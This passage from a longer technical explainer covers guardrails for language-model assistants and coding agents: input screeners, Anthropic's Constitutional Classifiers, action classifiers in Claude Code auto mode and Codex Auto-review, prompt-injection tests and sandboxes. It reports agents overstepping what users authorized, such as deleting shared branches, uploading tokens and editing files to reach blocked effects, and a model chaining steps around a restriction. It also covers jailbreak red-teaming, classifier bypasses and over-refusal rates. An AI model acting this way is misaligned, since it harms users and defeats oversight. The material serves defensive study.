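OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the manual for its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, uses the homework case as an example. The screener is a small agent instructed only to detect whether the user wants help with maths homework. The program sends it the customer's message and gets back a true-or-false value with a short explanation. If the value is true, the guardrail triggers a "tripwire", an error that stops the run before the support agent starts. The developer's code catches the error and determines what the customer sees.

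Input guardrails in the SDK run only for the first agent in a chain, not for any agent it hands the conversation to. Text that an agent picks up later, from a web page or a database, needs a separate check, like the probe that scans tool results in Anthropic's Claude Code.

The policy can be a single sentence, as in the homework example, or come from the main assistant's instructions. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) defines off-topic screening as a function of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's message. The function returns 1 if the message falls outside the assistant's job and 0 if it doesn't. It can also return a score between 0 and 1, so the developer can choose how high the score must be before the program blocks a message.

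The label is easy to get backwards. In OpenAI's guide, the tripwire triggers when the message is homework, but in the same example in *Guardrails*, another page of the SDK's documentation, it triggers when the message is not homework. A company that copied the second version would reject its customers' questions and answer homework requests. Testing the guardrail on one request of each kind would reveal the mistake.

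After a positive label, the program can refuse, answer with a warning, or send the user somewhere more useful. OpenAI says its separate Guardrails library blocks by default but lets developers suppress the error and handle the violation in their own code. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a service that helps scientists submit protein structures to a public archive. A light model call admits questions about submissions and refuses sales pitches and job applications. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes an assistant for university policies. When the assistant rejects a question as out of scope, it searches its documents for the question's keywords and, if it finds related material, suggests a version of the question that it can answer.

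The screening call can also fail to run, for instance because someone mistyped the model's name. By default, OpenAI's Guardrails library then reports that the tripwire wasn't triggered, and the request goes through. A strict mode raises an error instead. The default seems reasonable for a homework filter, but for a filter meant to block dangerous requests, a typo could disable the protection without anyone noticing.

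### Before the main call or alongside it

A program can wait for the guardrail's result before it calls the main model, or start both calls together and cancel the main one if the guardrail flags the input. The Agents SDK runs them in parallel by default.

Suppose screening takes 0.5 seconds and the full answer takes 4 (the figures are invented). A harmless request takes 4.5 seconds if the program waits for screening to finish before it starts the answer, and 4 if it runs both calls in parallel. The difference is more noticeable when the answer appears word by word. If the main model produces its first word after 0.6 seconds, the user waits 1.1 seconds for it with blocking and 0.6 with parallel calls.

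Blocking saves the cost of answering requests the guardrail rejects. The saving is small on ordinary traffic, because a guardrail that rejects 1% of requests can save at most about 1% of the main model's cost. It is larger for a public form that attracts a lot of spam, or when each request starts a long agent run.

The better reason to block is that, as OpenAI warns, an agent in parallel mode may already have run tools by the time the guardrail fires. If it has sent an email or issued a refund, cancelling the call won't undo that. A developer can get most of the speed of parallel mode and most of the safety of blocking by starting the main model at once but holding back its text and tool calls until the guardrail returns its verdict.

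The system also has to cancel the response when a check fires. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which paid participants tried to get past Anthropic's screening. An implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the check on the model's answer had fired, so one attempt at first seemed to have defeated the screening completely.

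### One call that does both jobs, or two

In 2024, Anthropic claimed that a separate screening call tends to work better than a combined one, and in March 2026 it made a similar claim about separate calls. It gave no figures for either claim. No published experiment appears to test the screening claim directly. Such a test would give one model the same policy in both arrangements, then count the harmful requests it answered and the harmless ones it refused.

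The nearest comparisons add a screener to a model that has no screening instructions. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested Jev, one of the decision models from the previous section, in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model. Without Jev, Qwen answered 73.2% of 720 harmful requests. With Jev, it answered 2.4%, but the share of harmless requests that went unanswered rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. Qwen seems to have been the base version, which isn't trained to refuse, so nearly any screener would have shown a large improvement.

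Sharma and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which, with only its safety training, blocked 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts. They also tested it with separate screeners, three of which were prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Specially trained screeners caught more attempts than any of these three, increased refusals less and cost less to run. This is good evidence for training a screener, but it doesn't show how Sonnet would have performed with a screening policy in its own prompt.

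*LLM Self Defense* (2023) gives the claim some support. It tested whether GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could identify harmful text in a new call, including harmful text they had written themselves. GPT-3.5 was right 98% of the time and Llama 2 77%. Both caught nearly all of the harmful text, so Llama 2's lower score came from false alarms. A model can therefore write something harmful and still recognise it as harmful when judging it is the only task. But these models, which are now old, judged finished answers, which are often easier to classify than requests.

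Other results favour a check inside the main model. *SafeSpec* (2026) compares a separate 0.6-billion-parameter guard with a much smaller component attached to the main model. The attached component refused far fewer harmless requests, and the paper suggests that the separate guard was too small to tell sensitive questions from dangerous ones. *ELOQ* (2024) tested whether models could spot questions that a given document couldn't answer. Classifiers that read a model's internal state were consistently better at this than the model was when asked directly, so the internal state apparently can contain the information needed for screening even when the model's answer is wrong.

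### What crowded prompts do to accuracy

Anthropic attributes the claimed advantage to a separate call letting the model focus on one consideration. If so, a model should follow each instruction less reliably as more are added to the prompt.

In 2025 Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested 20 models with IFScale, a benchmark that gives a model between 10 and 500 rules at once, each requiring it to include a particular keyword. According to the summary in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models held steady up to a certain number of rules and then declined more sharply. A company's support prompt may contain a few dozen rules, though many will be harder to follow than a rule to include a keyword.

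Part of the decline in some studies comes from multiplying the success rates for individual rules. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given one instruction at a time, included the required keywords 98% of the time but wrote the required number of sentences only 73% of the time. If a model follows each of ten rules 95% of the time, independently, it will follow all ten only 60% of the time. Moving each rule into its own call would leave that figure at 60%, because separate calls help only if the rules interfere with one another.

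In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found that tension between instructions is an important reason why performance falls as the number of instructions grows. A screening rule is a likely source of tension, because it tells the model to refuse some users while the rest of the prompt tells it to help them.

But combining tasks can also improve the results. In *Multi-Task Inference*, Son, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 did up to 12.4% better when it got two or three related sub-tasks in one call instead of separate calls. The single call also took less time. They had expected models to do better with separate calls.

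Splitting a task across several calls can reduce accuracy when it hides information from some of them. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on maths problems using a chain of four calls. It solved 15.0% when each later call received only the previous call's output and 55.5% when every call also received the original problem. A single call solved 79.5%. An input guardrail mostly avoids this loss because the main model still receives the user's own words. But the screener may lack context. If it receives only the latest message in a long conversation, it can't interpret a request like "now do the same for the other one".

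For an assistant with a short prompt and one simple rule, a single call may well screen as accurately as two. A separate call looks more useful when the main prompt is already crowded or the screening policy is several pages long. Even when accuracy is the same, a separate call lets the team screen with a cheaper model and change the screening policy without retesting the main prompt.

### Kinds of screener

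Small trained classifiers are the oldest kind of screen. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe, and the classifier learns to separate them without seeing the written policy. It is fast and cheap to run, but a new policy requires new examples and retraining. One of the off-topic classifiers in the 2024 methodology paper has only 33 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the smallest models most developers would use to answer customers.

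A trained screener can do very badly outside the policy it learned. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several on cases based on the European Union's AI Act and reported F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1. The first two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's line of open screening models, averaged 0.130 and 0.478. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail scored 0.283 and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety 0.002. A company with an unusual policy therefore can't assume that a ready-made classifier will enforce it, though these scores don't measure how well the products catch the harms they target.

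Decision models such as Jev accept the question at run time. According to its maker's figures, reported in *Jev offers a cheaper way to make AI decisions* (Witteveen, 2026), Jev usually answers in 70 to 500 milliseconds and costs $0.042 per million input tokens. At that price, screening a million requests of 500 tokens each, policy included, costs $21. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's main test, Jev blocked 97% of the harmful requests and 9.6% of the harmless ones. The false alarm rate on ordinary traffic should be lower, because the harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of questions chosen because they sound dangerous, such as how to choke an opponent in judo.

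Narrow questions suit these models better than broad ones. In *PremiseCheck* (2026), a paper on fact-checking peer reviews, Jev and three other decision models scored 50 to 57 when they judged a whole comment. When another model first split the comment into separate claims, they came within a point of GPT-5.5's score for judging the whole comment. A screener might likewise do better with a list of specific prohibitions than with the single question of whether a request is harmful, though nobody seems to have tested this.

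In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models that read a written policy along with the content, reason about how the policy applies, and return a label. A developer can change the policy by editing a document, so a games forum, for example, could add a rule to flag posts about cheating. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives F1 scores of 82.9% for both models on a public set of moderation examples and about 79% to 80% on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot queries. The original gpt-oss models, without the extra training, scored 2.5 to 4.2 points lower. The report doesn't give the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately.

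The models were much less accurate with several policies in one prompt. The larger one labelled an item correctly under every policy only 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.6% for the smaller one and 43.2% for GPT-5, a much bigger model. This measure is strict, because a screener that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right about 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't report how the models did on the same policies one at a time, so combining the policies may not have caused the low scores, but a team with several policies should test them both together and separately.

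OpenAI lists two limitations. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and reasoning about every item is slow and takes a lot of compute. In some launches, up to 16% of OpenAI's total compute went to its internal version of the tool. To reduce this, OpenAI uses small classifiers with high catch rates to select the content that needs the slower review.

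Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are trained on examples generated from a written policy. This "constitution" lists kinds of content to allow, such as explanations of the properties of household chemicals, and kinds to block, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A model writes requests and answers for each category, and software translates and paraphrases them for variety. Changing the policy still requires retraining, but nobody has to collect thousands of new examples by hand.

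An early version was so strict that it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of allowed content and adjusted the thresholds. The improved system, with one classifier for requests and one for answers, blocked over 95% of the jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Sonnet alone. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model. In a separate comparison on requests from the human testers, the classifier for requests alone cut the success rate from about 14% to 2%, and adding the classifier for answers reduced it to 0.5%.

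Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the request classifier with one that processes both the request and the answer as the model generates it. This made the screening more accurate but required more compute, which they offset by running a lighter check first. In the final version, the lighter check is a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal state. It requires almost no extra compute because the main model has already produced that state.

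| System | Screening cost (older system = 100) | Production requests refused | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design, separate request and answer checks | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier that sees both sides | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Cheap classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

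The savings in compute are very large. The drop in refusals is smaller than in the paper's headline comparison, which is between the new 0.05% and the 0.38% from 2025. The researchers' own rebuild of the older design refused only 0.073%. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one of the weaknesses counted in the last column. At the older system's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the improvement there could still be luck.

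Developers can't easily rank these kinds of screener because each set of results is based on different requests and a different policy. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, notes that there is no common standard for evaluating guardrail models.

### When almost every request is harmless

In most of these test sets, a large share of the requests is harmful, unlike in ordinary traffic. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a guardrail blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 9% of the 10,940 blocked requests are harmful.

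A perfect catch rate would leave that share at 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. When harms are rare, a developer who wants users to trust a block should therefore reduce false alarms first.

The effect of the false alarms depends on what the program does next. If it shows a warning or suggests another way to ask, most of the 9,990 harmless users lose a few seconds. If it suspends their accounts, the guardrail may do more harm than it prevents. If a person reviews every blocked request, they will read more than ten harmless requests for each harmful one and may start approving requests out of habit.

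At that rate, a random sample of 5,000 requests would include about five harmful ones, too few to measure a catch rate. Sharma and colleagues measured catches on a purpose-built set and refusals on real conversations, and most teams will need to do the same. Results also depend on which harmful examples are used. With Jev screening requests, Qwen answered 0.4% of those in AdvBench, a widely used set of blatantly harmful prompts, but 7.5% of the harmful ones in XSTest.

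### Second stages, votes and stacked checks

A second check can raise or lower the number of false alarms, depending on how the program combines the verdicts. The table uses the same million requests and assumes that every check has the same two rates and makes its mistakes independently.

| Rule for blocking | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct | Checks per request |
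| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One check | 950 | 9,990 | 9% | 1 |
| A second check must confirm each block | 903 | 100 | 90% | 1.01 |
| At least two of three checks | 993 | 298 | 77% | 3 |
| Either of two checks | 998 | 19,880 | 5% | 2 |

Confirmation is the improvement that needs the least compute because the second check runs only on the 1.1% of requests that the first one flags. It lets a few more harmful requests through, but the developer can compensate by making the first check stricter, since a false alarm there only triggers another check. Anthropic's final system works this way. Its probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refuses 0.05% of traffic, so more than 99% of the exchanges the probe flags go ahead.

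Real checks make some of the same mistakes, as the judges of maths solutions did in Iyengar's experiments. If the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 4,995 harmless users are still blocked and only 15% of blocks are correct. Running the same prompt three times on the same model will probably help much less than the table suggests. In its 2024 guide, Anthropic suggests using several prompts that check different aspects of the content, with different vote thresholds to balance false alarms against misses.

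False alarms add up when any one check can block a request by itself, which is usually the case when a company has separate guardrails for violence, medical advice, personal data and so on. If *k* independent checks each have a false alarm rate *f*, the combined rate is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. Five checks at 1% block 4.9% of harmless requests, and ten block 9.6%, even though each check may look accurate to the team that owns it. Splitting a broad policy into ten narrow questions has the same effect unless each question has a much lower false alarm rate than the broad one.

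Cognetti and Krishnamachari's second design stacked two checks. Jev blocked a request outright only if it scored at least 0.9. For scores between 0.3 and 0.9, Qwen wrote an answer and Jev judged it without seeing the request. Compared with the single check, this cut the share of harmless requests that went unanswered from 10.8% to 4.0%, but raised the share of harmful requests answered from 2.4% to 5.6%.

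The higher threshold, not the second check, produced the gain for harmless users. Without the review of answers, only 1.6% of harmless requests would have gone unanswered, and Qwen would have answered 6.5% of the harmful ones. Jev blocked 13 of the 79 answers it reviewed, and one of the researchers read those 13 and found six of them safe. One of the harmless requests it stopped was about how to stage a massacre for a television show.

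## Approving what an agent is about to do

An agent can do serious damage in response to a harmless request. Suppose a developer asks one to clean up old branches, meaning the versions of her code on her laptop, and it deletes branches on the server her whole team uses. Her message contains nothing an input guardrail should block, and the text of the delete command contains nothing harmful for a text filter to detect. The last chance to catch the mistake is just before the command runs.

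Anthropic describes an incident like this with its own models in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In other incidents, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a live database. The post lists four possible causes. The agent may be overeager and go further than the user would approve, misjudge what a command will affect, follow instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it did not then see this last cause in practice. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measures overeagerness with 500 harmless tasks that contain traps, and counts a run as overeager if the agent sets off at least one.

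As a safeguard, Claude Code originally asked users to approve most actions. Users approved 93% of these prompts, and some turned them off with a setting called "dangerously skip permissions". In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model decides instead of the user. Anthropic presented it in *Auto mode for Claude Code* as a safer way to leave an agent working alone on a long task. By November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

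### From proposed action to result

Ordinary code handles the easy cases first. It blocks anything the user or the company has forbidden and allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search. Users can also allow particular commands in advance. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these permissions, such as running any Python program, because they would let an agent do almost anything unchecked. The code also allows edits to files inside the project, since the developer can review and reverse them later.

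Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which at launch was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a written policy. The first call is instructed to err towards blocking and returns a single token, yes to block or no to allow. If the answer is yes, a second call gets the same input, except that the final instruction is to reason carefully before deciding. The provider can therefore reuse nearly all of its processing from the first call.

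According to Anthropic's manual, the policy has several levels. Some actions, such as sending private code or secrets to an outside service, stay blocked even if the user asks for them. Others are blocked unless an exception applies or the user has requested that exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes the agent to overwrite the branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. If the classifier returns no usable verdict, the action doesn't run. OpenAI's Guardrails library does the opposite by default (see the previous section).

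When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After 3 denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user for input. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the session.

A separate probe scans tool outputs, including web pages and file contents. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning before passing the output on. An attack therefore succeeds only if the agent acts despite any warning and the classifier then allows the action.

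Subagents, which carry out part of a task for the main agent, need extra checks. Inside a subagent, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's message, so a task the user never wanted would look authorized. So the classifier reviews the task before the main agent hands it over. When the subagent finishes, the classifier also reviews its actions, in case something the subagent read misled it, and adds a warning to the results if there is a problem.

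### What the classifier is allowed to read

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the exact commands and their inputs). Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the tools' outputs. A separate call already avoids much of the self-attribution bias described earlier, but the classifier also has to judge the action itself, without explanations that could persuade it with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this".

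Removing tool results protects the classifier from prompt injection. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier never receives the file, but it can still detect that the command sends passwords to an address the user never mentioned. The disadvantage is that the classifier can't trace where some details came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

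Anthropic also tested giving the classifier more and less input. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at judging overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The post gives no figures for these comparisons. It also doesn't separate the effect of adding messages from the effect of adding tool results, so either one might have been harmless by itself.

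By August, Anthropic was giving the classifier more context. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, it now gets a list of the files that have changed. It also gets information about whether a code upload's destination is public or private, because an upload that is routine when the destination is private can be a leak when it is public.

OpenAI made a different choice for the equivalent feature in Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's manual page, *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees relevant tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up with read-only commands. It could find out where job abc123 came from, but hostile text in a tool result can also reach it.

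### Fewer false alarms and more misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms on real calls | Misses on overeager actions | Misses on synthetic leaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If nearly all the real calls were harmless, the first stage raised about 850 false alarms and the second cleared all but 40 of them, or about 95%. The second stage also cleared about 11% of the overeager actions that the first had caught. When almost every action is harmless, adding the second stage makes the system far less annoying to use, but it lets more of the rare dangerous actions through.

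The 17% is a rough figure because it represents about nine actions out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so it leaves out any harm that nobody noticed, and the interval doesn't account for that omission.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

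Even a low false alarm rate can make a false block likely over a long run. If each harmless call has an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, a run of 200 checked calls has a 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ chance of at least one false block, or about 55%. A system that ended the session at the first block would needlessly stop more than half of such runs. In auto mode, a false block usually leads to one retry, because the agent reads the reason and tries another way. These runs would almost never reach the limit of 20 denials by chance, since they average less than one false block each. With the first stage alone, they would average 17, and about a quarter would reach the limit.

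*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic post, reports that the software company Gusto found a denial in roughly 10% of its sessions. Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But by the same calculation, at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked calls would contain a denial even if every action were harmless. Someone would have to read the denials to know how many were right.

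The results were much worse in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026). They wrote 128 requests for software operations work in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Part of the problem was that 36.8% of all actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing a file.

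On the 160 actions that the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones. It therefore caught 29.7% of the bad actions, slightly below its false alarm rate, so its verdicts on these requests were almost no help in telling bad actions from good ones. Ji and colleagues note that their test doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests and Anthropic used real sessions. They tested the early April version, before Anthropic's later changes. However, Anthropic had also found, in the misses from its own test, that the classifier struggled to decide how much a vague request permits.

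### Compared with a person clicking "approve"

A check with these error rates may still be better than the human approval it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports several comparisons, all of which Anthropic ran, paid for or took part in.

In the clearest study, it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked in a practice environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the program replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). In 800 cases only auto mode stopped the command, and in 6 cases only the tester did. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

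The gap is too large to be chance, but the testers had little reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. A developer whose customer database was at risk would probably read the prompts more closely. The published results also cover only dangerous commands, so they don't compare how often people and the classifier block safe commands on the same work.

Ordinary users don't seem especially careful either. By August they were approving 97% of permission prompts, although they rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and auto mode adds a check for those users.

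Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. Another model rated the harm in each session and how clearly the user had requested that harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. A Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when he works on production systems so that he can check every call himself. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more of the work that could cause serious harm. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode, and the post doesn't give the rate of harm across all sessions.

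Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic also reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure includes the attacks it used to improve the classifier, so the results on unseen attacks are better evidence that the changes work on new ones.

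### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released its own replacement for human approval in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can edit only certain files and, by default, can't use the network. Actions inside the sandbox run without review, but a separate agent decides whether to allow any action outside it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustration from use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 prompts.

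They argue for a separate call because the main agent's training pushes it to finish the task, so it may treat a permission rule as an obstacle, while the reviewer has no task to finish. At launch, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting. OpenAI found that more capable models were better at recognizing both danger and what the user wanted.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of actions that users had also approved, which implies a false alarm rate of about 0.9%. But users approve nearly everything, so some of the reviewer's refusals may have been right. On synthetic tests, it caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that involved running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data. It caught 90.2% of injections when all categories were included, such as deleting files. Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to matter.

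These rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which was measured on real actions. Codex's reviewer also handles only actions that leave the sandbox, while Claude Code uses its classifier without a sandbox unless the user sets one up.

Like auto mode, Auto-review returns a reason for each denial and stops the agent after 3 denials in a row. It also stops the agent after 10 denials in the last 50 reviews, a limit that is less likely to end a very long run than a fixed total. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, and the reviewer considers that approval along with the policy.

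### How much the guardrail adds against prompt injection

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products against prompt injection in July. The test had 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, and each ran 10 times per model. An attack counted as successful if it led to irreversible harm, such as leaked private data or financial fraud.

| Models | Attacks that succeeded with checks off | With the product's checks on |
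| --- | --- | --- |
| Recent Claude models, average | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Anthropic emphasizes that no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, but almost none succeeded without it either. If the 0.09% success rate without auto mode covers the same three models, about 2 of 2,160 attempts succeeded, and auto mode could have prevented only those two. The test is good evidence that these models resist this set of attacks, but it shows very little about how much auto mode helps.

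The guardrail's contribution is easier to measure with GPT-5.6 Sol, because more of the attacks succeeded against it. With its checks on, successful attacks fell from 137 to 42 out of 720, or by 69%. Some of that reduction may come from the sandbox, since the Full Access setting used as the baseline removes both the sandbox and the reviewer. Even with its checks on, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the Claude models with theirs off. The choice of main model mattered more for resisting prompt injection in this test than the choice of guardrail.

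The attackers had developed their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and hadn't adapted them to any of the models or guardrails in the test, which a determined attacker would do. Repeating each scenario 10 times also adds less information than testing 10 different scenarios would. Even if none of 72 scenarios succeeds, as many as about 4% of similar scenarios could still succeed. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the Codex figure may already have been out of date.

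### Why a sandbox is still necessary

The main objection to these systems is that a model's verdict is only probably right. When auto mode launched, the developer Simon Willison argued in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that agents should run in a sandbox that restricts file access and network connections deterministically. He noted that the default rules let an agent install any package on the project's existing list. If the list doesn't fix the exact version, the agent may install a release that an attacker has just tampered with, as happened to users of LiteLLM, a popular package, on the morning of the launch. A sandbox might not have stopped the installation, but it could have stopped the package from sending stolen passwords to an unapproved address.

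The objection is strongest for prompt injection. A check that catches most of an overeager agent's mistakes reduces the damage roughly in proportion, but an attacker can keep trying until something works and then use it against everyone. In August, Willison made the same distinction between accidental damage and injection, and wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved injection. Security researchers have since reported ways to bypass auto mode, and *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes one of them.

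Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but hard to maintain, because each new capability needs its own configuration and many tasks require network access. It intends auto mode for people who would otherwise turn off the checks, and advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. For actions that must never run, Anthropic tells companies to write fixed deny rules, which ordinary code enforces before the classifier runs. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says auto mode doesn't require a sandbox but that adding one gives further protection. Treating the sandbox as optional seems too relaxed for an agent that reads untrusted web pages and has access to valuable secrets.

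A sandbox controls what an agent can reach, but it can't detect whether the user wanted a particular action. An agent that needs database access for its job may also be able to delete a table. A developer can use the sandbox to limit the worst outcome and the classifier to catch bad actions that the sandbox allows. OpenAI's design is similar, and OpenAI likewise warns that Auto-review is not a deterministic guarantee. If the reviewer gets too many routine requests, OpenAI advises developers to adjust the sandbox first.

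Both products also judge actions mostly one at a time, which becomes a problem in long runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model took steps that each looked acceptable but together got around a restriction. OpenAI paused the model's use and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can stop it for the user to inspect. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them than before, and those they missed were minor.

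A sandbox can also give the checker better evidence. The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a file in each project determines what it deletes, so the same command can erase source code elsewhere. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that runs each command in a sandbox first. A model then reads a short report of the changes and decides whether to keep them or restore the earlier state.

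Caper was tested inside Claude Code in place of auto mode's built-in classifier. Both setups used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the checker. On 682 tasks where carelessly carrying out a legitimate coding request would cause harm, such as leaking login details or deleting data, harmful outcomes fell from 14.8% with auto mode to 10.0% with Caper. On 102 tasks where a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, they fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Because neither model was Anthropic's, the results are better evidence about the two designs than about auto mode as Anthropic runs it.

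Another of their experiments helps explain the difference. When a checker without the report was given the full conversation instead of the command alone, harmful outcomes on the tasks with hidden harm fell from 44.1% to 17.6%. However, the share of matching safe-tool tasks that it blocked rose from 52.0% to 61.8%. With the report and the command alone, harmful outcomes were 1.0% and the checker blocked none of the safe tasks. The added text had mainly made the checker block more often, while the report let it tell the two kinds of task apart.

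Running commands in the sandbox added about half a second to each one the checker allowed. But Wu and colleagues can undo only changes inside the sandbox, so they had to block its network access. As a result, a command that sends an email or charges a card can't be tested there unless the developer provides a fake service. A malicious tool could also detect the sandbox and run harmlessly until a later run outside it.

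## What loops cost in deployment, and when they are removed

Running a command in a sandbox before approving it adds about half a second. An evaluator-optimizer loop adds much more because the user waits while it writes and evaluates each draft in turn.

The calls also reread much of the same text, so an agent's token use grows with both the number of calls and the length of the history, as *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on cheaper coding agents, points out. *Tokenomics* (2026) measured token use in ChatDev, a multi-agent system for writing software. Across 30 tasks with GPT-5, the phase in which a programmer agent and a reviewer agent took turns used an average of 59.4% of all tokens, including those used for the programmer's revisions.

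### A budget for three rounds

Suppose a generator writes a 2,000-token report from 20,000 tokens of reference documents. An evaluator reads the same documents and the latest draft, then writes 500 tokens of feedback. For each revision, the generator also receives all earlier drafts and feedback. A round is one draft and the feedback on it. Both calls use Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Each draft takes 30 seconds and each piece of feedback takes 10. The times and token counts are invented.

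| | Calls | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching | Waiting time |
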